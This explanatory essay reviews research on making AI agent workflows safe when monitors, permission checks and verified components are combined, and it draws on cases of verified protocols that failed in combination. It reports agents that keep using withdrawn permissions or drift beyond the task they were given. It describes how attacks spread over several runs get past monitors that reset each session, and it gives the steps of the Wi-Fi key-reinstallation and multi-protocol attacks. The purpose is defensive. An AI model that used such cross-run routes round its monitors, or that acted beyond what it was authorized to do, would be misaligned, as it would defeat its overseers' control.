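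These checks apply to one plan at a time. In the firm's case, one plan writes the summary to the folder and a later plan attaches it to an email, so neither plan contains the whole route from the complaints to the supplier. CaMeL can block the email only if the tool that opens the folder supplies the right tags for the file, so the firm has the same problem as with ChainCaps.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, argues that restrictions on data must remain enforceable across tasks and agents. It describes a multi-agent version of CaMeL that passes trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so the receiving agent's planner doesn't read the data as instructions. *APPA* (2026) similarly argues for tracking data from end to end, because separate filters on each tool don't provide a guarantee for the whole system. In its tests, no attack succeeded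 in 1,320 protected runs, and utility ranged from 64.2% to 91%.

### Exceptions that are safe one at a time

Few firms could work under complete noninterference, because a published total of refunds depends on what each customer received, and an encrypted file depends on its contents. Firms therefore allow exceptions, called declassification. In ChainCaps, an exception is a signed, single-use token for one request and the data behind it.

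The exclusive-or example shows how such exceptions can combine. If the secret may go only to staff, then 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101 may go only to staff too, and ChainCaps would block its publication. But an employee who knows that 1101 reveals nothing without the key might reasonably grant an exception. If the key's own list allows publication, another workflow can publish the key without an exception. Anyone can then combine the two to recover the secret, and the theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that nobody grants exceptions.

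To prevent this, whoever approves an exception needs to know what else the firm has released or will release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) mentions two lines of earlier work that could help. One measures how much information a release reveals, not only whether it reveals any. The other, a system called Anosy, tracks the knowledge that accumulates over several releases. With the refund totals, such a system could allow the total of 430 for ten customers and then refuse the total of 390 for nine of them. This works only if both workflows record their releases in the same place. GAAP, another system in the review of access control, keeps a history of disclosures across tasks.

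## Do the guarantees last over many runs?

The proof that refunds never exceed 60 a day covers any number of days, because every step that starts with r ≤ 60 also ends with r ≤ 60. But the proof describes a model whose only state is one number. A real agent carries much more state from one run of a workflow to the next, and the monitor that checks it often starts each run with an empty record, so a rule can hold in every run and still fail over a month of runs.

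### What the agent keeps and what the monitor forgets

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents whose behaviour depends on earlier interactions. Besides memories, such agents may keep lists of unfinished tasks, permissions that users have granted, login credentials, and triggers for acting unprompted. Their past payments and messages also persist in the outside world.

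Each of these can go out of date. A task list may show an order as open after someone has cancelled it, and a credential may keep working after the user meant it to expire. If a firm restores an agent from a backup, the agent may repeat calls it made after the backup and pay the same bill twice. Ding and colleagues found that few works deal with permissions directly. Those works describe ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire. Only 72 of the 435 works dealt with what entitles stored information to influence an action, and only 27 offered a way to roll back a mistake.

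Monitors usually have the opposite problem. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Does Not Compose* that every defence of this kind they know of begins each run in the same initial state, whatever happened in earlier runs. This makes a monitor easier to analyse, and some records should reset. The day's refund total goes back to 0 at midnight because the rule covers one day. But the rule that whoever changes a supplier's bank details may not pay that supplier isn't limited to a day. If the monitor's history is empty every morning, the agent can change the details on Monday and pay the supplier on Tuesday. The firm has to decide how long to keep each record, based on the rules that use it.

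### Two histories that look the same

Suppose the agent prepares an order on Monday and puts it in a queue. Overnight, a manager approves or rejects the order in a separate system. On Tuesday, the agent takes the order from the queue and proposes to pay. If the monitor has access only to what happens inside each run, and the runs look the same whether the manager approved or rejected the order, it has to treat both cases alike.

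Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare a harmful history with a harmless one, each spread over several runs. A monitor that keeps no record between runs raises an alarm equally often in both if its inputs across all the runs, including any memories the agent recalls, have the same probability distribution in each. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful histories therefore also stops 90% of the harmless ones that resemble them.

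A more capable monitor would do no better, and neither would one that stored the same observations for longer. The monitor needs evidence from outside the runs, in this case the manager's decision. If that evidence always differs between the two histories, a monitor that checks it can be right every time. It also has to check before the payment, since detecting the problem afterwards doesn't prevent it.

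The proof is short because the monitor gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because resetting the monitor doesn't by itself make two histories look alike to it. The agent may recall the relevant facts during the current run, where the monitor can see them. In practice, the firm's monitor needs access to records such as approvals, rejections and the sources of tasks.

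### A risk record that does not fade

Wu and colleagues built a defence called LoopHarness, which wraps around an existing monitor and keeps its own records across runs. It checks where new tasks came from, protects the agent's memory from tampering, and compares what the agent reports with what its tools did. It also keeps a risk score and halts the agent when too many suspicious actions accumulate.

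Let Ξᵢ be the score after run i. Then

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢΞᵢ₋₁),

where rᵢ is the highest risk for which LoopHarness found evidence of an attack in run i, and γᵢ controls how fast old risk fades. Normally γᵢ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Once LoopHarness detects a clear breach of its rules, such as a task with a forged source, γᵢ becomes 1 and stays there, so the score can't fall again. An action's importance doesn't raise the score, and neither does a verifier's uncertainty. A large but authorized deletion therefore doesn't restrict the agent's later work.

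A score that always fades gives only temporary protection. Suppose LoopHarness blocks sensitive tasks while the score is at least 0.5, the score is now 0.8, and each quiet run multiplies it by 0.7. After one quiet run the score is 0.56 and the block remains, but after two it is 0.392 and the block ends. In general, a score of ρ falls below a threshold of θ after

⌊log(ρ/θ) / log(1/γ)⌋ + 1

quiet runs, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This number stays the same however long the agent operates. In a test with the settings above, the fading score stopped every forbidden action after one quiet run, but 97.0% of the attacks succeeded after two. With the permanent score, none succeeded after one, two or four.

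LoopHarness has no procedure for clearing the permanent score, which is a serious drawback. In episodes where an attack did nothing except make the score permanent, the agent never completed all its tasks, whereas an agent without LoopHarness always did. A false alarm that made the score permanent would presumably be just as disruptive. The firm would need someone with the authority to investigate and clear the score.

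### A limit on the damage over any number of runs

Wu and colleagues also bound the harm that can get past LoopHarness. Let U be the total number of unauthorized irreversible actions, such as payments, that the agent takes in all its runs. The expected value of U satisfies

E[U] ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ.

The symbols on the right mean the following:

- B is the number of suspicious irreversible actions at which LoopHarness halts the agent.
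- m is the largest number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one run, and also the most it can take between two checks of the count.
- δ is the lowest probability with which the verifier, a language model, catches a run containing an unauthorized action that the written rules accept.

The first part of the bound, B + m − 1, covers unauthorized actions that break the written rules. Each such action adds 1 to a counter. When LoopHarness last let the agent continue, the counter was at most B − 1, and the agent could take at most m more actions before the next check. This part is certain and doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

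The second part, m/δ, covers actions that the written rules allow but the firm would not. Each run that contains such an action has a probability of at least δ of being the last, because LoopHarness halts the agent when the verifier catches one. The expected number of such runs is therefore at most 1/δ, and each contains at most m of these actions. If B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the whole bound is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8, however many times the agent runs.

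The bound assumes complete mediation, a counter that never goes down (even after a restart), and a value of δ that holds whatever has happened before. The last assumption is the weakest. With δ = 0.01, the second part of the bound rises from 4 to 200. When Wu and colleagues tested LoopHarness against an adversary who knew how it worked, it dealt successfully with as few as 50.8% of attempted attacks, or 39.2% if the verifier used the same model as the agent. They caution that these rates don't estimate δ directly, and a limited set of tests can't establish it for every history.

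Eight unauthorized payments are also too many if the firm's rule allows none. The firm should still enforce the daily limit by checking it and making the payment in one indivisible step, and use LoopHarness for errors that its own rules can't describe exactly.

### How well LoopHarness worked

Wu and colleagues' main test used 200 tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a benchmark with simulated tools. They tried five kinds of attack on each task, or 1,000 attacks per defence. Between 88.4% and 97.6% succeeded against agents with simpler defences or none, and 0.1% succeeded against LoopHarness. In matching episodes without an attack, agents with LoopHarness completed 96.9% of the target tasks, and agents with no defence completed 97.4%.

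The contrast is so large partly because Wu and colleagues aimed each kind of attack at one part of LoopHarness. For four of the five kinds, a defence could detect the violation only by combining records from several runs, which the simpler defences did not do. When the researchers removed the part designed for a given attack, that attack's success rate rose by at least 96 percentage points. This is good evidence that each part stops the attack it was designed for, but it is little evidence of how LoopHarness would handle attacks that none of its parts was designed to stop.

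A second test used attacks that leave evidence within a single run. The ordinary defence let through 2.9% of them over five runs and 6.2% over both ten and twenty. LoopHarness let through none. The levelling off matters for estimating long-term risk because a fixed rule that blocks something once will block the same thing every time, so the firm can't work out a yearly failure rate from one run alone. By contrast, a defence with a fresh 5% chance of failing in every run would probably fail within fourteen runs.

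### Work that continues after permissions change

Stored tasks can also become wrong because people change who may see or do what. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CoSec*, tested 13 combinations of agent software and language model in simulated groups that share an agent. In 96 scenarios, the permissions changed before the agent handled the request that counted. For example, someone left a group or changed role, or two groups merged. The researchers sorted 795 of the resulting security failures into four patterns:

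| What the agent did wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Continued earlier work after the permissions had changed | 29.9% |
| Treated wider access as access to everything | 25.5% |
| Trusted restricted content because its source was familiar | 25.2% |
| Kept using a permission that someone had withdrawn | 19.4% |

The most common pattern could occur at the firm if Reporting emails a weekly customer summary to an employee who then moves to another department. The permission was correct when the agent took on the task, but the task stays on its list, so the emails continue after the move.

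Chen and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the figures don't show how often these mistakes happen in ordinary use. A firm that checked only whether the work was done could easily miss the mistakes, because every combination completed at least 91% of the legitimate work in these 96 scenarios.

Reminding the agent to respect the boundaries did not reliably prevent privacy violations. With one language model in the OpenClaw agent system, a reminder cut the violation rate across all of CoSec's scenarios from 82.7% to 58.7%. With the same model in Hermes, another agent system, the rate stayed at 96.2%. Chen and colleagues conclude that something has to check authorization before the agent writes information, shares it or passes it to a tool.

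### Permissions that only narrow

Even when nobody changes the permissions, an agent can gradually move beyond its task. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this authorization drift in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free times in a calendar. The assistant reads the calendar, searches related emails for context, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Its accounts permit every call, but the user asked only for free times.

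Their checker, RAC, starts from what the user authorized and updates the remaining permissions after each accepted step. For the files and other resources that the agent may use, the update is

new permissions = old permissions ∩ what this step allows to follow.

The agent's next call must fall within the result. The permissions can shrink but never grow, like the destination lists in ChainCaps. RAC lets the assistant read the calendar but blocks the email search. A blocked call leaves no record that could support a later call.

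Zhang and colleagues tested RAC on 1,008 workflows that contained a forbidden step. RAC missed none of them, and the best simpler method missed 509. Since the test cases came from the same kinds of violation that RAC's rules describe, the perfect score mainly confirms that the program implements those rules. On plans written by a language model, RAC blocked 92.8% of the forbidden steps it encountered, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method.

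In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) narrows permissions when one agent passes work to another. The second agent receives only the permissions that its own role allows and the first agent already has. It also inherits the record of what the first agent has spent. Otherwise, an agent that had spent 80 of its budget of 100 could give the second agent a fresh 100. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can affect never increase as work passes from agent to agent.

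The same system blocks combinations of actions that people have listed in advance as forbidden. In one benchmark, it stopped every attempt at data theft when it used the full list, but 39.9% of attempts succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair of actions from the list. The protection also lowered the agents' task completion rate, by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused actions that needed approval and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve them.

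Both systems keep their records for only one session. In RAC, a later session starts from its own grant, and Muruaga documents that the other system allows a forbidden combination if its parts are split across sessions. Extending the session indefinitely wouldn't solve this, because the agent's permissions can only shrink and it would eventually be unable to work unless someone renewed them. At each renewal, the firm should carry forward the records its rules still require, such as the amount already spent that day and the suppliers whose bank details the agent has changed.

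### Adding up small failure rates

An invariant never fails within the model it was proved for. But a firm can't prove some of the things it cares about, such as whether the language model picks the right customer. For these, it can only measure how often the agent goes wrong, and it needs to know how those rates combine.

Suppose each of 20 workflows breaks its specification on at most 0.1% of days. At least one of them then does so on at most

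20 × 0.1% = 2%

of days. This is the union bound, and it holds whether or not the failures are independent. The worst case is that no two workflows ever fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, the figure is 1.98%, and if all 20 workflows always fail together, it is 0.1%.

The rates have to be for the workflows running together. If the firm tested Refunds alone, the measured rate leaves out days when Purchasing would have spent the money between Refunds' check and its payment. The union bound can't correct for that, and it covers only the workflows' own specifications, not system-wide rules such as the daily limit.

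It also matters whether a failure rate is per day or per run. A rate of 2% of days allows about seven bad days a year on average. If a single run has a failure rate of 0.1%, a workflow that runs 100 times a day may fail on up to 10% of days.

### Contracts that hold with a stated probability

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts contracts to agents that sometimes fail. A contract contains hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly. To satisfy the contract, the agent must have at least a stated probability p of keeping every hard rule throughout the session, and at least probability p of recovering within k steps whenever it breaks too many soft rules.

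Recovery makes a large difference to long sessions. An agent that independently complies with 99% probability at each step has only a 36.6% chance of getting through 100 steps without a violation. If it corrects 95% of its violations in time, the chance that it corrects all of them is at least

1 − 100 × 1% × 5% = 95%.

This makes sense for a soft rule about the tone of an email, but not for a spending limit.

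Bhardwaj then considers a chain in which agent B works on agent A's output. Four conditions are meant to ensure that two satisfied contracts give a satisfied contract for the chain:

- **Interface compatibility:** A's output is of a type that B accepts.
- **Assumption discharge:** what A guarantees at the end, together with a condition on the handoff, implies what B assumes at the start.
- **Governance consistency:** A's rules permit no action that B's rules forbid.
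- **Recovery independence:** if A has to recover from a broken soft rule, the resulting state still satisfies B's assumptions.

The third condition is hard to meet when workflows do different jobs. For example, Refunds has to pay customers, which Purchasing's rules may well forbid. The conditions also don't cover interference between workflows. The argument uses A's invariants while A runs and B's invariants while B runs, so it doesn't show that B preserves what A achieved, or that a third workflow won't disrupt the handoff. The firm would still need rely and guarantee conditions for any state the agents share.

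To calculate a probability of success for the chain, Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition, conditional independence. Once the handoff has gone well, B's chance of success must not depend on what happened inside A. The chain then succeeds with a probability of at least p_A × p_B × p_h, the product of the success probabilities of A, B and the handoff. For five agents that each succeed 95% of the time and four handoffs that each succeed 98% of the time, this lower bound is about 71.4%. The union bound gives at least 67% without assuming independence, so the assumption raises the lower bound for this chain by only about four percentage points.

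### Two checks that fail together

Independence matters much more when a firm uses one check to back up another. Suppose two language models review every payment, and each misses 1% of the bad ones. The table compares this case with the 20 workflows.

| How failures coincide | At least one of 20 workflows fails | Both checks miss a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 2% | 0% |
| Independently | 1.98% | 0.01% |
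| As much as possible | 0.1% | 1% |

Assuming the workflows are independent does little harm because independence is close to the worst case, but assuming the two checks are independent can make the risk look a hundred times smaller than it is.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, published six months after the first paper, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested whether agents fail independently. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another, and scored the results with fixed rules instead of a language model. When the agents used the same model, they both failed on 2,177 (90.0%) of the 2,418 missions where at least one failed. Both failed on 36.3% of all same-model missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if failures were independent.

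Each agent failed on more than a third of the missions, so the 90% figure may not apply to checks that rarely fail. But the experiment gives a strong reason not to multiply the miss rates of two checks that use the same model. Giving the second agent a different model made the failures coincide significantly less often. Choosing the two models from different vendors had no significant further effect.

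The follow-up also changes the advice for chains. When failures tend to coincide, a chain succeeds more often than the product of the agents' success probabilities suggests, because a second failure does no further damage to a mission that has already failed. Bhardwaj had warned that this product would be too optimistic if the agents shared a model.

The firm could also pair a language model with a check in ordinary code, such as r + x ≤ 60. Such code doesn't share the model's blind spots, though both checks may rely on the same mistaken specification. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach. When they made LoopHarness's verifier use the same model as the agent, attacks in the main test still succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 96.9% to 92.9%, mostly because the verifier stopped harmless work.

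### Measuring how failures coincide

If the firm can run a whole chain of agents, it can count how often the chain succeeds. If it has only measured smaller groups of agents on the same missions, Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest success rate the chain could have given those measurements. In one chain of four agents, results for single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding results for groups of three raised this to 41.2%. Without any joint measurements, four agents that each succeed 75% of the time would have a guaranteed success rate of 0%.

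Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures coincide can be misleading. Suppose three agents each succeed 60% of the time, and any two of them both succeed 46.5% of the time. One standard model then implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but the true figure could be as low as 33.0% with the same results for single agents and pairs. More data on single agents and pairs wouldn't correct this error, and would make a firm more confident in the wrong figure.

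The calculation from joint measurements also assumes that missions are independent and come from the same distribution. Persistent agents may not meet this condition, because one bad entry in an agent's memory can affect every later run. For continuous monitoring, Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a second method that doesn't need independence and stays valid whenever the firm decides to stop and look at the results. With either method, the guarantee applies only to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the firm measured, so the firm has to measure again after upgrading a model.

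## Where have verified systems failed when they were combined?

Much of the evidence about agents comes from constructed examples and benchmarks, many designed to provoke failures. Verified systems outside AI have a longer record. People have run them alongside other software, sometimes for years, and have traced in detail the failures that occurred when a verified component encountered something its proof did not cover.

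### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

A distributed system runs on several computers that must cooperate even when some crash or messages go missing. Such systems are hard to get right, so a few research groups have built them with machine-checked proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) searched three of these systems for bugs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, keep identical copies of a service on several servers. The third, Chapar, stores data under a weaker guarantee, roughly that nobody sees an effect before its cause.

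The researchers found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols, the rules the servers use to coordinate, although the researchers looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in two pieces |
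| Specifications | 2 | An assertion about a client program is always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports that false programs passed |

One of the interface bugs let a client send extra commands inside its data. Verdi's clients sent requests as text, with spaces between the parts of a command and a line break at the end. The interface code treated spaces and line breaks inside the client's data the same way. If a client asked for a record and put a line break in the record's name, the server read whatever followed as a second command and sent two replies to one request. The client expected one reply per request and had no other way to match them, so from then on every request received the answer to the previous one.

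The verified part of Verdi correctly carried out each command it received. Its proof assumed that those commands were the ones clients had issued, and the interface code broke that assumption. The firm could have the same problem if Refunds writes its payments to a text file for the bank, one payment per line. A customer who puts a line break in a payment reference might be able to add a payment that Refunds never counted towards r.

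The second bug was in IronFleet's specification. A service has to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice or the client resends it. IronFleet's program did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable duplicate detection, and the altered version still passed verification. They also combined the specification with that of a simple counter and proved that the combined specification allowed a single request to leave the counter at any value.

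IronFleet's developers agreed that the guarantee was missing but did not consider this a bug. They had proved linearizability, which requires operations to behave as though they happened one at a time, and they understood it not to cover duplicates. They added that the application running on IronFleet could remove duplicates itself. Linearizability can reasonably be read either way, which is dangerous for anyone who combines the parts. If the firm built its payment service on IronFleet and assumed that the proof covered duplicates, a later update could remove the seven lines, pass verification and start paying suppliers twice.

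A bug in the tools could have undermined all of IronFleet's proofs. The build tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, which reported no errors, so it missed a later message that the prover, the program that does the reasoning, had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed and built it, even if it contained a false assertion. The prover did crash for users of the published package, because the package contained incompatible libraries.

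These results come from only three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising too far from 16 bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The totals aren't comparable, because the deployed systems are larger, do much more and have far more users. But none of the three verified systems had protocol bugs, which is good evidence that the proofs worked for what they covered. The only earlier study of this kind that Fonseca and colleagues knew of tested 11 compilers, the programs that translate source code for a computer to run. It found more than 325 bugs, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof.

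They propose testing the places where verified and unverified parts meet. Their testing tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool breaks the program on purpose and checks whether verification then fails. If verification still succeeds, the specification is missing something. The firm could do this by hand, removing the check r + x ≤ 60 from Refunds and confirming that the proof fails. The same test would have exposed the specification in Moon and Varshney's experiment that placed no limit on which documents the agent read. But the tool makes its changes at random, and it needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to find one that exposed the gap in IronFleet.

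### A Wi-Fi key that devices installed twice

Those bugs arose where a verified program met unverified code. The best-known flaw in Wi-Fi security arose between two parts that both had proofs.

WPA2 was the standard form of Wi-Fi security for many years. When a device joins a WPA2 network, it and the router exchange four messages. This four-way handshake shows each side that the other knows the network's password, and it produces a fresh key that the two sides use to encrypt everything they send. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that the handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the key secret. Other researchers proved the encryption secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade, according to *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017). Vanhoef and Piessens then showed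 that an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic without learning the key.

The attack takes advantage of how the handshake recovers from a lost message:

1. The router sends the third message. The device installs the new key, replies with the fourth message and starts sending encrypted data.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message.
3. The router assumes that its third message was lost and sends it again.
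4. The device installs the same key again, which resets its packet counter.

The counter matters because the device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. After the reset, the numbers repeat, so the streams repeat too. Suppose the stream for a certain packet is 0110, and the device uses it to encrypt first 1011 and later 0011:

1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101

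0011 ⊕ 0110 = 0101.

The attacker sees 1101 and 0101. Combining them cancels the stream and leaves 1000, which is 1011 ⊕ 0011. An attacker who knows or guesses the first packet, 1011, can work out the second, because 1000 ⊕ 1011 = 0011. Guessing is often easy because much network traffic has a predictable form.

Both theorems remained true. The key stayed secret, as the first one states. The second assumes that a device never uses a packet number twice with the same key, and here the device did. The handshake could have prevented this by installing each key only once, but its proof did not model when a device installs the key, so the proof could neither guarantee a single installation nor reveal that the standard allowed two. In contract terms, the handshake guaranteed a secret key, while the encryption required both a secret key and packet numbers not yet used with that key. Nobody had compared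 the guarantee with the assumption closely enough to notice that the guarantee was weaker.

Other researchers later built a formal model that covers the handshake, the encryption and several related procedures together, and lets the attacker exploit repeated packet numbers. The attacks appear in the model when there are no countermeasures, but the researchers proved that certain countermeasures prevent these attacks and a much larger class of others.

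The firm could make the same mistake with the payment numbers it gives the bank to prevent a repeated request from paying a bill twice. The bank's part works as long as each new payment has a new number. If Purchasing restarts its count from 1 whenever it recovers from a crash, the bank will treat a new payment as a repeat of an old one and not make it, while Purchasing records the supplier as paid. A proof about Purchasing wouldn't reveal the problem if it modeled only amounts of money and not payment numbers.

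### Protocols that share a key

In the Wi-Fi case, one part passed its result to the other. Security protocols can also break each other when they run side by side and share only a key.

*Protocol Interactions and the Chosen Protocol Attack* (Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner, 1998) shows how an attacker could deliberately break a protocol's security by designing a new protocol that uses the same keys and interacts with it. The new protocol can be very strong by itself, so an expert who examined it alone might well approve it.

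It can also happen with protocols that nobody designed to interfere. Blot, Dreier and Lafourcade, in *Formal Analysis of Combinations of Secure Protocols*, looked for such attacks with Tamarin, a tool that searches for an attack on a protocol or proves that none exists in its model. One of their examples uses two protocols from an automatic generator. In both, Alice shares a secret key with a trusted server and wants to be sure that she is talking to Bob. When she starts the first protocol, she sends out a random number and expects to get it back inside a message encrypted with the key she shares with the server. She treats that message as evidence that Bob is there. In the second protocol, Alice may be the one who answers. When somebody who claims to be Bob sends her a random number, she encrypts it for the server with the same key. The attack uses one against the other:

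1. Alice starts the first protocol and sends the number 7315.
2. The attacker intercepts it and sends 7315 back to Alice as the opening of the second protocol, pretending to be Bob.
3. As the second protocol requires, Alice encrypts 7315 together with a new number and Bob's name, and sends out the result.
4. The attacker returns this encrypted message to Alice as the reply she is waiting for in the first protocol.

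Alice now believes she has reached Bob, who took no part in the exchange. The attacker never learned a key or decrypted anything, and the answer to Alice's question came from Alice herself. When Blot and colleagues checked each protocol alone, neither could mislead Alice about Bob in this way. Combining them broke the assumption that only the server or Alice's counterpart in the first protocol would produce a message of that form under that key.

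Even two versions of the same protocol can interfere with each other. Blot and colleagues analysed Needham and Schroeder's well-known protocol for giving two parties a fresh shared key, along with an amended version of it. Each version kept the shared key secret when used alone. When both ran with the same long-term keys, an attacker could learn a key that the answering party in the original version believed to be secret. Firms often run the old and new versions of a workflow side by side during an upgrade, so this result is a reason to check the two versions together as well as the new one alone.

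Cremers (2006), in *Feasibility of multi-protocol attacks*, found that 23 of 30 protocols from the literature were vulnerable to attacks that used another protocol with the same keys. Blot and colleagues analysed protocols from that study with their own tool and got the same results.

In the later analysis, 13 of the 14 protocols that Blot and colleagues tested alone failed at least one of the properties they checked, so the figure of 23 does not mean that 23 fully verified protocols failed. Some of those properties, however, may never have been goals of the protocols' designers. Pairs in which both protocols had a property alone and one lost it in combination are better evidence about composition. Canetti, Meadows and Syverson demonstrate attacks on published and widely used protocols, not just textbook examples. These attacks are impossible against a protocol alone, however many times it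 runs, but become possible when it runs alongside some applications.

### How to keep the messages apart

In the attack, Alice accepts a message from the second protocol as part of the first because nothing in the message shows which protocol it belongs to. Putting the protocol's name inside every encrypted message would prevent this. Alice's answer in step 3 would then begin with "protocol 2", and she would reject it in step 4. The attacker can't change the label without the key. Cremers sketches a tagging scheme of this kind.

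Labels like these allow a general proof. *Protocol Independence through Disjoint Encryption* (Guttman and Thayer, 2000) proves that a protocol's security does not depend on whether another protocol is in use, even if the two share keys, provided that they use encryption in ways that don't overlap. *Safely Composing Security Protocols* (Cortier and Delaune, 2009) proves a similar result for secrecy and several forms of authentication. A protocol that is secure alone stays secure alongside any number of others, provided that they all label their encrypted messages and never expose the keys they share.

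Such proofs turn any attack on the combination into an attack on one protocol alone. Suppose an attacker breaks protocol 1 with the help of protocol 2. Participants in protocol 1 never accept an encrypted message from protocol 2, because it has the wrong label. So the attacker could have replaced anything it took from protocol 2 and used successfully against protocol 1 with something it generated itself, such as a random number. After these replacements, the attack works without protocol 2, which contradicts the proof that protocol 1 is secure alone.

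This is close to the argument for workflows with disjoint footprints. The protocols share a key, but each uses a separate set of messages. It also takes just as little work, since nobody has to compare pairs of protocols.

The theorems cover only protocols that follow the rule. If a user agrees to run a new, unlabelled protocol with an old key, the theorems don't rule out the attack that Kelsey and colleagues describe. Whoever controls the key therefore has to refuse any unlabelled use of it, much as a monitor needs complete mediation.

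An agent's approvals need the same treatment. Suppose a manager sends the firm's agent a signed message containing "approved" and an amount. If Refunds and Purchasing accept the same format, the agent could obtain an approval for a refund of 50 and use it to pay a supplier's bill of 50. The signature would be genuine, and each workflow would have checked for an approval as its specification requires. The firm can prevent this by having the manager sign a message that names the workflow, order, payee and amount. Purchasing's monitor can then reject an approval that belongs to Refunds without knowing anything else about how Refunds works.

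### Apps in the same house

Home automation is a more everyday case of small programs sharing a system. On Samsung's SmartThings platform, people install separate apps that read sensors and control locks, lights and valves. Developers write these apps independently, and households combine them.

Suppose one app opens the valve to the sprinklers when there is smoke, and another shuts off the water when a sensor detects a leak. Each app works well alone. In a fire, the first app turns on the sprinklers, the floor gets wet, and the second app shuts off the water, which stops the sprinklers.

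Celik, McDaniel and Tan (2018) built *Soteria* to find such problems. It translates an app's source code into a small model of states and transitions, then checks the model against safety and security rules. They tested 65 SmartThings apps against 35 rules. Nine apps broke at least one rule on their own. Combining apps into groups produced 11 violations that did not occur in any of the apps separately.

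*IotSan* (Nguyen, Song and colleagues, 2018) checks a household's installed apps together with its devices and the settings that connect them. It found 147 vulnerabilities in 76 configurations that people had set up by hand. This total isn't a count of bad interactions alone, because the system also looks for faults in single apps and for problems that begin when a device or its connection fails.

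The sprinkler example shows why such interactions are easy to miss. Both apps control the flow of water, which a comparison of their code could reveal. But the first app also triggers the second by making the floor wet, and that link appears in neither program. The firm's workflows can also affect each other through the outside world. Refunds might email a customer about a late payment, and the customer might reply to an address that Purchasing monitors for supplier invoices. A list of what each workflow reads and writes inside the firm's systems would show no connection between the two.

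### Programs with several functions

A firm with many workflows might ask a language model to write the contracts that connect them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested models on a similar job in Dafny, the verification language that Moon and Varshney used. They assembled 300 programs of two to five functions, with each function's output feeding the next, and made sure that Dafny could verify every program. They then deleted the functions' contracts and asked 13 language models to write them again.

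On earlier benchmarks, which mostly involve single functions, more than 58% of the models' answers passed the verifier. The best model succeeded on 7% of the new programs in up to eight attempts, and most of the others succeeded on less than 2%. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a revised version at the machine-learning conference ICLR, adding 100 programs in which the functions are connected in other ways. In that version, the best model succeeded on 2% of the programs whose functions form a chain.

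The most common fault, found in 39.2% of the failures analysed in the first version, was a fragile specification. Suppose a function counts a customer's orders and always returns at least 1, and the next function divides by that number. If the first function's contract promises only a whole number, Dafny can't rule out a division by zero, because it checks the second function against that contract, not against the first function's code. The first function passes because it meets its contract, but the contract is too weak for the function that follows. When a model works on one function at a time, nothing in its input shows that the contract needs to be stronger.

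This is evidence about how well models write proofs, not about verified parts that failed. When a contract was too weak, the verifier safely rejected the program. The test was also harsh compared with how the benchmark was built. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the benchmark's verified programs by translating them from Python piece by piece, with up to ten rounds of corrections from the verifier, and succeeded with 564 of 1,200 (47%). When the same model had to restore the contracts in the first version's test, it succeeded 3.3% of the time with up to eight attempts. The tasks differ, because the model also wrote the code when building the benchmark, and the researchers discarded its failures. Even so, the contrast suggests that working in small steps with feedback from the verifier makes a large difference.

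Models have also improved since. *AxDafny* (2026) reports 92.7% on DafnyBench, an earlier benchmark on which the models in Xu and colleagues' first comparison scored 67.8%. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can complete proofs about software systems written in Rust, and is harder than older benchmarks for that language. With the same basic setup, the weakest model succeeded on 17% of tasks and the strongest on 94%. Neither paper tested models on the programs in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, so these results don't show how well today's models would write contracts that fit together. But the scores of 2% and 7% come from models that newer ones have long surpassed, and a firm shouldn't treat them as a limit on what AI can do.

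A more lasting problem is that a passing proof may rest on a contract that is too weak for the firm's purposes. Dafny detects when one function's guarantee doesn't satisfy the next function's assumption. It doesn't detect that the firm forgot to require each request to take effect only once, a requirement that IronFleet's specification omitted.

### How closely these cases resemble an agent's workflows

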